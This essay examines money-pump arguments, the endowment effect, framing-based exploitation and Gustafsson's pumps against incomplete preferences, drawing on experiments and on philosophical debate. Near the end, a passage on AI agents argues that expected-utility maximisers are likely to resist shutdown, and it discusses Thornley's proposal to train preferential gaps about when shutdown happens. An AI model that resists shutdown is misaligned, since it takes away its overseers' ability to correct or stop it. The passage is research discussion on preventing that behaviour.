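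Reluctance can also disappear. A shopkeeper feels no loss when a mug leaves the shelf. If our agent came to see its mug and its money that way, it would buy and sell at $4, and the exploiter would still make nothing because the agent's underlying values are orderly. The collector's values are cyclic, so only a large enough premium for parting with each print could stop the dealer. If he persuades her to think of her prints as stock for sale, the premium disappears and he can charge her the full $6 a round.

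If an exploiter could change what an agent counts as its own without making a trade, he could pump even an agent whose values are complete and orderly, like the one with the mug.

### A pump that works by description

The agent starts with no mug. The exploiter hands it one and says, "This is yours." A little later, he says that it must either pay for the mug or give it back. The agent now counts both the mug and its money as its own, so either choice is a loss. Paying p dollars counts as a loss of 2p and giving back the mug counts as a loss of 8, so the agent will pay up to $4.

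Once the agent has paid, the exploiter describes the trade differently. He says that the mug is an extra and that some of the money the agent handed over is still its own, waiting to be collected. The agent now measures gains and losses from a position in which it has that money and no mug. If the refund is r dollars, keeping the mug is a gain of 4 and a loss of r, which counts as 2r. Returning the mug is neither a gain nor a loss. The agent therefore returns the mug for any refund above $2.

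If the exploiter charges $3.95 and refunds $2.05, he gets his mug back and makes $1.90 a round. An agent that began with $100 would have $5 left after fifty rounds.

We saw that every trade accepted by an agent with straight-line values raises a fixed score, but the proof assumed that the agent counts whatever it gives up as a loss. This agent has straight-line values, and its score is 4 points for a mug and 1 for each dollar. When it returns the mug, however, it counts the mug at its plain value and the refund at double, so it accepts a trade that lowers its score by 1.95. The earlier payment had raised the score by only 0.05.

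The pump does not depend on the disputed idea that buyers feel the money they spend as a loss. If only the loss of the mug counts double, the agent will pay up to $8 to keep a mug it thinks of as its own, and will return a mug it thinks of as an extra for anything over $4. The exploiter then makes almost $4 a round.

If money does count double, there are four possible views of the same choice between a mug and a sum of money:

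| What the agent counts as its own | How the exploiter might put it | Price at which the agent is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| The money only | "Would you like to buy this mug?" | $2 |
| Both | "Pay for your mug or give it back." | $4 |
| Neither | "Take the mug or the cash." | $4 |
| The mug only | "What would you take for your mug?" | $8 |

The exploiter wants the agent to buy at a high price in this table and sell back at a low one. His best combination would be to send the agent a mug, bill it $7.95 and offer to cancel the sale. The agent will not cancel if it already thinks of the mug as its own and the money as gone. He could then buy the mug back for $2.05 by calling it an extra. He would earn $5.90 a round, almost as much as the $6 he loses when the agent's reference point follows its holdings.

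### Who chooses the description

An exploiter can run this kind of pump if the agent ranks two options one way under one description and the opposite way under another, and the exploiter can choose which description applies when he makes each offer. Neither ranking has to contain a cycle. At a price of $3, for example, our agent prefers the mug to the money when it thinks of the mug as its own, and the money to the mug when it thinks of the mug as an extra. Because both preferences are strict, the exploiter can take a little more money each time.

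Every agent with an endowment effect already meets half of this condition. At $5, it prefers the mug if it owns the mug and the money if it doesn't, so its preference between the same two options reverses with its point of view. This reversal protects the agent only because owning the mug makes it take the view that favours the mug. If an exploiter can make the agent feel like an owner before it pays and like a non-owner afterwards, he can use the same two rankings against it.

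A trader may not need to control how people describe a good if he can predict it. Some people think of a jacket as theirs while they are wearing it in the shop, and as clutter a week later. A trader who knew this could sell them the jacket in the shop and then buy it back for less.

However, real ownership makes the exploiter's job harder. People grow attached to things quickly, and an agent that has paid for a mug and put it on its desk may not believe that the mug is an extra. If the mug is a gift, the agent can keep it and pay nothing, so the exploiter loses the mug. The exploiter needs the agent to feel like an owner while still accepting that it has to pay.

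Ownership may not be the only thing that sets the reference point. On another theory, people compare outcomes with what they expect to get. *Expectations as Endowments*, by Fuster and Ericson, reports that people who were less likely to be allowed to trade an item were more likely to choose to keep it. If the theory is right, an exploiter could also shift his customers' reference points by making promises.

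### Do people rank the same options differently?

Experimenters have found the kind of reversal the pump needs, at least between groups. Munro and Sugden cite a 1997 experiment by Ian Bateman and colleagues that measured how much money people would give up to avoid losing a good, which is the exploiter's "pay or return" question. The amounts fell between the buying price and the selling price, like the $4 in the table.

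Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, compared mug owners with people choosing between a mug and cash. In one part of the study, 53 executive education students at Northwestern University each called a coin toss, and those who called it correctly got a mug. The winners marked the amounts for which they would trade in the mug. The losers marked whether they would rather have the mug or the money for each amount on a similar list. Everyone could leave with a mug or with cash, but the owners valued the mug at $5.96 on average and the others at $4.05. At an offer of $5, a typical owner would keep the mug and a typical loser of the toss would take the money.

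These were different people, though, and the owners really did own their mugs. A stronger test would take the same person through both descriptions with real money, first asking her to pay for a mug she has on trial and later offering her a smaller refund for an "extra". None of the experiments described here did that. They mostly show that the gap can shrink or vanish.

### Traders who stop hesitating

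The economist John List ran exchange experiments like Knetsch's with people who trade sports cards and memorabilia. His 2003 study found no significant reluctance to swap among the most experienced traders, who made six or more trades a month, usually over several years. In a 2004 study, regular card traders were also more willing to swap mugs for chocolate bars, though they did not trade in either.

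Experience may not have caused this, because people who are happy to part with things are more likely to become traders. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2011), List therefore decided at random who would get experience. At a card show near Chicago in September 2007, he recruited 60 people who normally made no trades, gave each of them a piece of memorabilia and offered to swap it for another. He then gave half of them about $25 worth of cards to trade and, for every trade they made, a ticket in a lottery with a $500 prize. He repeated the exchange test with different goods in December and February.

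| Share who swapped | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with cards and lottery tickets | 10% | 34.5% | 55.2% |
| People without them | 13.3% | 10.7% | 20.7% |

If ownership made no difference, about half the people should have swapped. Of the two groups, only the one with trading experience reached that level.

List acknowledges that the samples were small and that the lottery tickets may have led people to think he wanted them to trade. Both points matter because a swap rate well above half would suggest that some people could be money-pumped. If the true rate were 55.2%, at least one person in ten would have swapped whichever item they held, and a dealer could have charged those people to trade back and forth. But 16 of the 29 people traded, and chance could easily explain the difference from the expected 14 or 15. The result is consistent with people choosing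 by their tastes, whichever item they started with.

List also reports, in other work, that experienced traders' selling prices were about $17 lower than novices', while their buying prices were only $2 to $4 higher. Experience therefore seems to narrow the no-trade band mainly by lowering selling prices, as we would expect if traders come to see their goods as stock. For someone with tastes like the collector's, this would make it cheaper for a dealer to get her to trade her print for the next one.

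### Forcing people to trade

People may not need years of trading to lose their reluctance to swap. Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, suggest that people avoid swaps because they distrust trading itself. They might fear a hidden cost, a bad deal or offending someone. The paper calls this *trade uncertainty*, as distinct from *choice uncertainty*, which is doubt about which item one prefers. Trade uncertainty more easily explains why the card traders readily swapped mugs, since dealing in cards teaches people little about the value of mugs. But in an ordinary market people can refuse trades that make them uneasy, so they miss the experience that would reassure them.

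To test this, they had 74 participants in Martinique, mostly economics students, take part in three rounds of trading, with coffee and rice, then crisps and cola, then notepads and pens. In some sessions, people could choose whether to trade. In others, anyone who still had their original type of item at the end of a round had to give it back. Afterwards, each participant received a rewritable DVD or a pack of copy paper and, alone with the experimenter, could exchange it for the other.

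After free trading, 31.9% made the final exchange, compared with 46.3% after forced trading. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the evidence is suggestive. Choosing to trade seems to have taught people little. In the free sessions, three of the ten people who had traded at least twice made the final exchange, as did three of the ten who had never traded.

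Engelmann and Hollard concede that the forced rounds may have led people to think the experimenter wanted them to trade. They reply that a wish to please the experimenter would also be a concern about trading, unrelated to which item a person prefers.

An exploiter could use the same method. A dealer who wants to trade the collector around her cycle of prints might begin with a few exchanges that are clearly good for her, or make her regret having refused one. Her reluctance could wear off before he starts to charge her if it comes from distrust of trading, but good exchanges may do less if it comes from attachment to her prints.

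### Turning the gap on and off

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler changed the procedures that experimenters use to hand out goods and record choices, and people's tendency to keep the item they were given disappeared. In *Exchange Asymmetries Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Endowment Effect Theory* (2007), they conclude that features of the usual experiments, rather than loss aversion, had produced this tendency.

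According to Engelmann and Hollard, Plott and Zeiler looked at how the experimenter gives people their item, the wording used, hints about which item is worth more, where the item is when people choose, and whether others can see the choice. Someone who has just received a mug as a present may feel rude swapping it. If the experimenter chose the mug for her, she may also suppose it is the better item.

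An earlier paper by Plott and Zeiler, from 2005, studied the gap between buying and selling prices. A forum thread, *Is the Endowment Effect Real?*, quotes its conclusion that the gap can be "turned on and off" while the good stays the same. Plott and Zeiler found the gap with the usual procedures but not with a full set of controls against misunderstanding. One commenter objects that two of the three experiments gave people 14 rounds of paid practice, which might train them out of the effect, although the experiment without practice had broadly similar results.

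The same commenter points out that in the experiments with no gap, the buyers held mugs and had to say what they would pay to keep them. If so, Plott and Zeiler may have made the buyers feel like owners, as our exploiter does with his "pay or return" offer. In the mug example, feeling like an owner raises the buying price from $2 to $4, or from $4 to $8 if people do not feel their spending as a loss. In the second case, the buying price equals the selling price, so the gap closes.

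Either way, whoever runs the trades can considerably affect the size of the gap. A dealer could copy the procedures, for instance by never presenting a print as a gift, and leave his customers less reluctant to part with things. To pump customers with orderly tastes, though, he would have to reverse the gap, not just remove it, so that they would pay more for an item than they would accept to give it up.

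### Reluctance that fades as trading goes on

A reference point that follows holdings can also make later trades easier. *In the Long Run We All Trade* describes a "momentum effect" in economies where people trade repeatedly. In theory, the endowment effect reduces trade at first, and momentum can then weaken or remove the endowment effect. In the paper's experiment, willingness to trade rose sharply from the first period to the second. Participants also seemed to become more sophisticated, and the endowment effect faded more than the theory predicted.

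Munro and Sugden's agent with apples and pears shows how momentum can arise. It approached its resting point in stages, and each trade made the next one in the same direction more attractive. But the trades did not make the agent more willing to go back, so an exploiter could not use this kind of momentum to return it to its starting point. If people in the experiment also learned to ignore what they happened to own, only their underlying tastes would protect them, as with List's experienced traders.

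### Seeing the switch coming

An agent facing the exploiter with the mug could defend itself by noticing that it is returning for $2.05 something that cost it $3.95. People in framing experiments often change their answers when someone points out that two descriptions fit the same options. The agent could also follow a rule of never returning a thing for less than it paid, without working out which description is right. But the rule would block some good trades, since a person who has come to dislike a $4 mug would do well to take $2 for it. An exploiter might also get around the rule by using different goods each time, which makes the prices harder to compare.

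An agent that foresees the refund offer can reason backwards. If it pays $3.95 now, it will end up without the mug and $1.90 poorer, so it gives the mug back at once and keeps all its money.

This works only if the agent can predict how it will feel later, and people seem to be poor at that. In another experiment, Loewenstein and Adler showed students a mug and asked some of them to imagine owning it and say how much they would trade it for. They then gave everyone a mug and made real offers. At Carnegie Mellon University, the students who had made predictions expected to ask $3.73 on average but asked $5.40, while those who had made no prediction asked $6.46. At the University of Pittsburgh, the three figures were $3.27, $4.56 and $4.98.

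The students had no incentive to predict carefully, so at Northwestern, Loewenstein and Adler told another 53 people that they had an even chance of getting a mug and asked them for selling prices that would apply if they got one. The average was $4.16, close to the $4.05 for people choosing between a mug and cash and well below the $5.96 for actual owners. On a scale from 0 (predicting the effect of ownership perfectly) to 1 (not anticipating it at all), they scored 0.94. Of the 34 who then won a mug, 17 wanted to raise their price and three wanted to lower it.

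By itself, this mistake does not expose anyone to a money pump. Someone who buys a mug thinking she could easily sell it again will find that she doesn't want to, and Loewenstein and Adler describe such people as trapped by their choices. The exploiter's pump would work only if people made the opposite mistake and, while the mug felt like theirs, overlooked that they might later let it go for $2.05. Loewenstein and Adler suspect that people misjudge any position other than their own. They suggest testing whether owners overestimate what non-owners would pay, but did not run that test.

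Better foresight can also weaken the protection that attachment gives. Munro and Sugden remark that a person with a mug may refuse to swap it for a chocolate bar even though, if he made the swap, he would almost immediately prefer the chocolate. They call this a form of myopia. A person who foresaw the change would have less reason to refuse, and would be left with his underlying tastes. That does no harm if those tastes are orderly, but the collector's are not, so she is better off not knowing how soon she would get over the loss of a print.

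The most reliable defence is for the agent to keep its own record of what it owns and measure every offer against it. The exploiter's descriptions then have no effect, and he loses $6 a round again. He can still try to make it less clear what the agent owns by using trial periods, deposits and sales that the agent has to cancel.

People may already have part of such a record. Loewenstein and Adler mention an unpublished experiment by Kahneman and Loewenstein in which receiving an object did not lead people to rank it higher among other objects. They became more attached to it only when they had to exchange it. If people do have a stable ranking, they could consult it whenever a salesman's description makes an offer look unusually good.

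### Can a rational person be open to framing?

Most decision theorists hold that preferences should not depend on how the options are described, a rule known as the *extensionality principle*. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez disagrees. In his example, Agamemnon must either sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia or abandon the Greek fleet. He prefers obeying the goddess Artemis to failing his ships, and failing his ships to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences "quasi-cyclical" and argues that they can be reasonable when a situation has several important sides.

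Agamemnon ranks the same two options in opposite ways under two descriptions, so he seems to meet the condition for the mug pump. But he can sacrifice his daughter only once, and nobody can charge him to undo it. Ivanković's review *José Luis Bermúdez, Frame it again* notes that most of Bermúdez's examples concern people in the grip of indecision, whose preferences do not simply move them to act. If their preferences did, and the choices were reversible, these people might go round in loops like the victims of a money pump. Ivanković wonders whether these are preferences at all, or only considerations that a person weighs before forming one.

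Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, proposes reading preferences that change with framing as preferences that hold other things being equal. Other things being equal, Agamemnon would rather obey a goddess than fail his men, and would rather fail his men than kill his daughter. But other things are not equal when obeying the goddess means killing his daughter. On this reading, neither preference settles what he should do, and an exploiter cannot count on him to act on either. The mug agent is different, because each description leads it to hand over money or the mug.

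Lau's other suggestion is to treat the description as part of what a person chooses. "Keeping my mug" and "buying an extra mug" would then be two different options, and someone could value them differently without breaking the extensionality principle. This could make sense of a person who cares about keeping things that are hers, but it would not protect her from the pump. She has no mug at the start or end of each round, so neither description applies, and she finishes each round $1.90 poorer.

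## Does refusing to trade answer the stronger money-pump arguments?

Most of the exploiters discussed so far deal with people who consider one offer at a time. Someone who foresees the whole series of offers can stop partway. In the simple pump, she accepts the one free trade she wants and refuses the next. Philosophers have responded by designing pumps in which foresight itself leads the agent to pay.

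### A pump for agents that look ahead

Wlodek Rabinowicz built a pump of this kind in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). It relies on a persistent exploiter, who repeats any offer the agent refuses. Gustafsson presents it with three offers in total. If an agent that holds A refuses to swap it for C, it will get the same offer again, accept it, and then swap C for B. If it accepts C the first time, it can make a third trade and end up with A⁻, which is A less a small payment. It prefers A⁻ to B, so it makes all three trades, knowing that it will end up with A⁻.

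This pump is weak because the agent has to predict what it would do after making a mistake. If the agent thinks one foolish refusal might lead to others, the prediction fails and so does the pump. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz removed the problem in their 2020 paper by asking for the money at the start.

Their pump works on the print collector, who prefers the forest to the harbour, the portrait to the forest, and the harbour to the portrait. She owns the harbour. The dealer tells her in advance that he will make up to three offers and will leave as soon as she accepts one:

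1. She pays a small fee and keeps the harbour.
2. She swaps the harbour for the portrait.
3. She swaps the harbour for the forest.

If she refuses all three, she keeps the harbour and pays nothing. But she knows that she would accept the forest if the dealer offered it. Refusing the portrait would therefore leave her with the forest, and she prefers the portrait, so she would accept it. This means that refusing to pay the fee would leave her with the portrait. She prefers to keep the harbour, so she pays.

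She doesn't need to assume she would think clearly after a mistake. If she could reach the forest offer without having made one, she would be thinking clearly and would take the forest. But that would make refusing the portrait just before a mistake, so she can't reach the forest offer without one. By the same reasoning, she can reach the portrait offer only by mistakenly refusing the fee. Gustafsson adds that a longer version can make an agent with circular preferences pay more than $1,000,000 for something it already has. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes another series of choices in which reasoning backwards leads such an agent to defeat itself.

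### Does attachment to the harbour help?

Suppose again that the collector wants a premium k before she will part with a print she owns. Without this attachment, she would pay up to $4 to exchange the harbour for the forest, so a premium of $4 or more makes her refuse the exchange. She can then expect to keep the harbour if she refuses every offer, so she has no reason to pay the fee. Her reluctance to trade stops the pump at the forest offer, even though the dealer never expected to get that far.

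A smaller premium leaves her worse off than no premium. She would lose the harbour by taking either the portrait or the forest, so the premium doesn't affect her choice between them, but it does raise the fee she will pay to be left alone. She prefers the harbour to the portrait by $1, and paying also saves her from parting with a print she is attached to, so she will pay up to $1 + k. That is $1 with no attachment and $2.50 with a premium of $1.50.

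The dealer can do better still by attaching prices to the portrait and the forest. These cost him nothing, because she pays the fee and he never has to carry out the other offers. The table shows the prices at which she is just willing to go along. (He would shade each by a cent or so.)

| Premium k | Forest, in exchange for the harbour | Portrait, in exchange for the harbour | Fee to be left alone |
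|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | She pays $4 | She pays $5 | $6 |
| $1.50 | She pays $2.50 | She pays $3.50 | $6 |
| $3 | She pays $1 | She pays $2 | $6 |
| $5 | She receives $1 | Free | $6 |

The fee is $6, the sum of the three pulls, whatever the premium, because the premium lowers what she would pay for the forest by the same amount as it raises what she would pay to avoid losing the harbour. When she took one offer at a time, a premium of $2 was enough to protect her, and at $3 the dealer lost $3 a round. Here no premium protects her, as long as she believes that he will make the later offers.

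Foresight would protect a collector from the simple pump, but here it leads her to pay the fee. A short-sighted collector, who compares each offer only with what she has, does better. She refuses the fee at once, since she would be paying for a print she already owns. She also refuses the portrait, and then takes the forest if the price is acceptable.

### An agent whose ranking depends on what it holds

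The pump works on the collector because her preferences are circular even while she keeps the harbour. The agents that Munro and Sugden study have one consistent ranking for each bundle they might hold, and any circle in their preferences appears only as their holdings change.

The agent with the rank and salary values completed the cycle of trades when it took one offer at a time. Suppose instead that it holds the full professorship and considers all three contracts at once. Moving to the associate professorship scores −13 + 9 = −4, and moving to the assistant professorship scores −14 + 17 = +3. From there, it ranks the assistant professorship first, the full professorship second, and the associate professorship third. It therefore refuses to pay a fee, turns down the associate professorship, and takes the assistant professorship for free.

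Any such agent is safe if it foresees how its ranking will change, the offers eventually end, and it can always refuse. If it has refused every offer before the last, it still has its original holdings and its original ranking. It can refuse the last offer too, so it ends up no worse off by that ranking. One offer earlier, refusing would therefore lead to a result at least as good as its original holdings, so it will accept only if accepting leads to something at least as good as that result. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offer, back to the first. The agent therefore never ends up with its original holdings and less money.

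A person whose tastes change with ownership can avoid these pumps if she can predict the changes. This is hard to do, since Loewenstein and Adler's students predicted the effect of owning a mug very badly. Gustafsson excludes people whose tastes change from his argument by assuming that preferences stay the same throughout.

### Refusing on principle

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed self-regulation as another defence for agents with circular preferences. The agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would not have picked from the full list of results. The collector would never pick "the harbour, less a fee" from a list that included the harbour on its own, so she refuses to pay.

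Gustafsson replies that the reasoning against her refusal still holds, and he also builds a pump that works on self-regulating agents. In a version with prints, the collector starts with a ticket that gives her an equal chance of each print. Before the draw, the dealer offers to leave her alone for a fee. If she refuses, then after the draw he will offer to exchange whatever print she has won for the one she prefers to it, at a price. She knows she would accept, which would give her an equal chance of each print again, but with less money. She would rather have the draw and no further trading, but she can't count on herself to refuse the exchange. She would have rejected both paying now and paying later, but self-regulation can't rule out both, so she pays the smaller amount now.

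Attachment does help her here. If she becomes attached to a print as soon as she wins it, she will pay at most 4 − k, 1 − k or 1 − k dollars for the exchange, depending on which print she won. The average is 2 − k. Before the draw she is not attached to any of the prints, so she will pay at most this average to avoid the exchange. That is $2 with no premium, 50 cents with a premium of $1.50, and nothing once the premium reaches $2, which was also the threshold for the simple pump.

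### Gustafsson's case for complete preferences

The agents discussed so far have had circular preferences, but Gustafsson argues that a *preferential gap* alone makes an agent irrational. An agent has such a gap when it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. The law student has one because she can't rank the law place against the philosophy place, and adding a small fee to either doesn't make her prefer the other.

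In the broker's original scheme, the agent swaps law for philosophy and then philosophy for a worse law place. This doesn't prove Gustafsson's point, because she isn't rationally required to accept either swap. He needs a pump in which she is rationally required to pay, and he prepares for it by defending a rule of caution.

Suppose she can keep the law place, or give it up for a later choice between philosophy and the law place less $1. If she gives it up and ends with the law place less $1, her series of choices was irrational, because she could have kept the place for free. Gustafsson assumes that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences were already irrational. He argues that the later choice wasn't irrational, because by then the free law place was gone and she did not prefer philosophy to what she took. This relies on a principle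 he calls *Decision-Tree Separability*, that only the options an agent can still reach bear on what it is rational to choose now. So the irrational choice was giving up the law place. He also assumes that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so giving up the law place was irrational even if she goes on to choose philosophy.

Gustafsson agrees up to this point with the student who keeps what she has, but he then uses the rule of caution against her. The broker announces four offers and again leaves as soon as she accepts one.

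| The broker's offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 to be left alone | Law, less $1 | He asks for $2 |
| Pay $2 to be left alone | Law, less $2 | He offers philosophy for free |
| Swap law for philosophy | Philosophy | He offers philosophy for $1 |
| Swap law for philosophy and pay $1 | Philosophy, less $1 | She keeps law for free |

She has no preference between the two results of the final offer, law and philosophy less $1, so neither choice would be irrational. If she refuses the free philosophy place, she therefore risks ending up with philosophy less $1, and she doesn't prefer law to that. Caution requires her to take philosophy while it is free. When the broker asks for $2, she is choosing between law less $2 and philosophy, which she can't rank, so she might choose either. If she refuses to pay $1, she therefore risks paying $2, and she doesn't prefer philosophy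 to law less $2. So caution requires her to pay $1 for the law place, which she could have kept for nothing.

The argument needs several further premises. One is that gaps are symmetrical, meaning that if a small fee on law leaves the student undecided, some small fee on philosophy does too. Gustafsson argues that her perplexity is about the comparison itself, so a small difference on either side shouldn't resolve it. Another premise is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. He also assumes that preferences which would force a person into irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in all of them. The student can't reply that she will never meet such a broker, because Gustafsson isn't trying to show that she is likely to lose money.

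Gustafsson answers the worry that it is too much to ask people to have a view on every pair of options by defining a preference as a disposition to rank two things if one were to compare them. A person can have such a disposition without having made the comparison, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum.

### Which premise does the student deny?

A student who follows status quo maintenance refuses all four offers and keeps the law place without paying anything. The argument fails for her at the final offer, where Gustafsson claims she might swap but her policy is to refuse.

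What she denies depends on how she understands her policy. If keeping what she has is only a habit, she can agree that swapping would not have been irrational. Gustafsson's rule of caution concerns what she could reasonably do, not what she will do, so he would still say that she should have taken the free philosophy place. He counts her as irrational even though she keeps all her money. That is harsh on someone who knows her own habits, and it depends on his premise that what she will actually choose later makes no difference.

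If a student who holds the free law place thinks reason requires her to keep it, she denies Decision-Tree Separability, on which what she should choose doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Another student might hold the philosophy place less $1 and have the chance to swap it for the free law place. Both students choose between the same two outcomes and differ only in their pasts, yet under this policy each should keep what she has.

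Gustafsson answers her as part of his case against *resolute choice*, the idea that an agent can escape a pump by sticking to a plan. Some resolute agents would follow the plan even when they prefer to leave it, and he argues that acting against one's own preference at the moment of choice is irrational. Others would change their preferences to fit the plan, which he takes as an admission that the old preferences were at fault. Others would care about not having been pumped, and he replies that a lost chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost.

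The student does none of these things. She is closest to what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, in which an agent follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to leave it, so she never has to act against a preference. Gustafsson asks why she should stick to the plan when the final offer comes. When she made the plan, she didn't prefer law to philosophy less $1. She passed over philosophy less $1 only because she could have had philosophy for free, and she no longer can. So he sees nothing irrational in swapping now.

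Gustafsson asks for a reason that applies at the moment of the final offer. The student's reason comes from the whole series of offers. If she always keeps what she has when she has no preference between it and the offer, nobody can lead her from a thing to a worse version of it, and she never turns down anything she prefers. Mandler would accept this reason because he judges agents by the outcome of their choices. Gustafsson would not, because he thinks a rule about a series can't guide anyone unless it bears on some single choice in it.

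Rabinowicz takes a position between them. He also thinks that actions should be judged rational or irrational one at a time, so he doesn't think rationality requires resoluteness. But he questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational, and whether an irrational series of choices must include an irrational choice. Suppose the student is torn between a ranking that puts philosophy first and a ranking that puts both law places, with and without the fee, above philosophy. Swapping law for philosophy is right by the first ranking, and swapping philosophy for the law place with the fee is right by the second. Only the two swaps together are wrong by both rankings. Gustafsson replies that she would make the first swap only if she were short-sighted or mistaken about what she would do next, and that the wrongness of the pair gives her no guidance at either step.

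### Safe without being consistent

Money-pump arguments are supposed to show that agents should be consistent, so it matters whether an inconsistent agent can be safe from exploitation. *On money pumps* (2001), by the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden, formally defines invulnerability to money pumps and adds a second requirement, *maximal opportunism*. Roughly, and as the names suggest, invulnerability means not losing money to an exploiter, and maximal opportunism means not passing up gains.

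The second requirement is needed because invulnerability to money pumps is too easy to achieve. A collector who refuses every offer for the rest of her life is invulnerable, however confused her tastes are. To learn anything about her preferences from money pumps, we have to require more than invulnerability.

Cubitt and Sugden prove that behaviour can be both invulnerable to money pumps and maximally opportunist while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. To derive an agent that chooses by a single ranking and obeys the *sure-thing principle* (if you would choose the same thing whichever way an event turns out, you should choose it before you know), they must combine opportunism with two further conditions. An economist who wants consistency must therefore defend those conditions on other grounds.

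Their result helps classify the agents in the earlier examples. A student who keeps what she has unless she sees a definite improvement is guaranteed not to lose money to the broker, but she may miss a gain that requires a swap she has no view about.

### Artificial agents that keep what they have

Many writers on AI safety have similarly argued that a sufficiently capable AI system will act as an *expected-utility maximiser*, scoring every outcome on one scale and choosing the action with the highest average score, because any other agent would throw away things it values.

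John Wentworth questioned this in *Why Subagents?*. He imagines an agent that won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but prefers a pizza with both toppings to either. No utility function describes this agent, because the function would have to rank one topping above the other or make the agent willing to switch freely between them. But the agent's preferences contain no cycle, so nobody can money-pump it.

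Wentworth suggests thinking of this agent as a committee in which every member has a veto. If one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, they agree to add a topping but never to replace one with the other. He argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, and that it needs only finitely many members if there are finitely many options. Mandler's cautious agent, which moves only when all its reasonable rankings agree, works the same way. Wentworth also thinks markets behave like this, because the distribution of wealth among traders affects what the market as a whole will accept, and traders never vote to redistribute their own wealth.

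In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, examines the theorems people cite for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or else do worse than it could have done by its own standards. He finds that none of them says this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, says that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, one of which is completeness, but it doesn't mention losses. Only money-pump arguments link failing to maximise expected utility to losses, and they are not theorems, because they rest on assumptions that may be false.

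He rejects Gustafsson's principle of separability. He proposes that an agent with preference gaps should never choose something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. In the broker's four-offer scheme, a student who follows this rule won't take the philosophy place for $1 after refusing it for free. She can therefore refuse the free place without risk, and has no reason to pay the broker to go away.

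Thornley also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what is coming. Suppose the agent gives up A to reach a choice between X and Y. It does this only if at least one of them is not worse than A. If X is worse than A, the rule excludes X and the agent must choose Y. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers X to Y. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have given up A.

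Gustafsson's reply to the student has less force here because it concerns what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking what capable artificial agents will do. Such an agent doesn't need a reason, when it chooses, to take account of an option it turned down earlier. It only needs to behave that way, and it has an incentive to, since the rule protects it from money pumps without making it give up any option it prefers. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity and the other conditions assume completeness, so Thornley thinks they fail too.

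He has an objection to *Why Subagents?* as well. Suppose an agent can trade A for B and then B for A⁺, which is A with a small improvement. If it trades only for what it definitely prefers, it refuses B and keeps A, though it could have had A⁺. Under his rule, it can trade A for B, then either keep B or trade it for A⁺.

However, the rule requires more memory. An agent that keeps what it has needs to know only what it holds, while Thornley's agent must remember every option it has refused. One commenter on EJT's post asked whether that memory might be better used for something else. Similarly, in *Choices Without Preferences*, once traders who followed precedents began to forget, they lost their advantage over traders who simply refused to trade.

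Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, argued that the distinction would not last. An agent that remembers its past choices and sticks to them will, after enough of them, look as if it had complete preferences. Bossert and Sprumont's theorem supports him up to a point, since some complete ranking fits the choices of any agent whose moves contain no cycle. But many rankings may fit, and which one emerges can depend on the order in which the offers arrived. The ranking therefore can't be used to predict the agent's choices beforehand, which was the purpose of the argument about AI. Thornley replied that one must first say what the agent's preferences are about. An agent that pays to go from vanilla to strawberry to chocolate and back to vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades.

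A commenter in the thread *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* is more sceptical about memory. They grant that memory can defeat a particular pump, but think this leaves open whether we should describe the agent as having preferences at all. On this view, money-pump arguments assume from the start that we want to describe a system as trying to achieve things in the world.

Wentworth later argued the other side in a sequel, *Why Not Subagents?*, reasoning that the members of a committee can make deals with one another. Suppose the pizza committee has one pepperoni pizza and one mushroom pizza, and each member counts only pizzas with its favourite topping. After a coin toss, someone will offer either two pepperoni pizzas for the mushroom one or two mushroom pizzas for the pepperoni one. Once the coin has landed, one member will veto the trade. But if they agree beforehand to accept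 either offer, each member gets three favourite pizzas half the time and none otherwise, an average of 1.5 instead of 1, so both would want the deal. With enough such deals, the committee would come to act as if it had a single exchange rate between toppings, and the gaps in its preferences would close.

Thornley's side answers that the agent itself, not only its imagined members, has to prefer the deal. If it does and it looks ahead, it will already choose the plan of accepting either offer, without changing its preferences; otherwise, it is under no pressure to commit itself. The agent does prefer the pizza deal, but that deal settles only what it does about this coin toss. It doesn't give the agent a preference between one pepperoni pizza and one mushroom pizza when nobody is tossing a coin.

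The disagreement matters for shutting down AI agents. Expected-utility maximisers are likely to resist shutdown, because they will usually have a preference about whether it happens. Thornley has since proposed training AI agents to have a preferential gap between early and late shutdown, so that they prefer neither, even when one is made slightly better. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to change when it is shut down. If capable agents tend to close their gaps by making deals with themselves, the effect of this training might not last.

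## What does inertia cost the agent?

An agent that refuses every offer is safe from money pumps, which is why Cubitt and Sugden also required that an agent not pass up gains. An agent that is merely reluctant to trade still misses some gains, because it refuses trades that would have made it slightly better off or led to something better. It may also overpay a seller who has noticed that it never leaves.

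### Trades that don't happen

Suppose a seller owns a mug, and the seller and a potential buyer each value it at an amount drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If they trade whenever the buyer values the mug more, they trade half the time. Each trade produces a total gain equal to the gap d between their values, whatever the price. When the buyer values the mug more, a gap of size d has probability density 1 − d, so the average gain per pair is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6.

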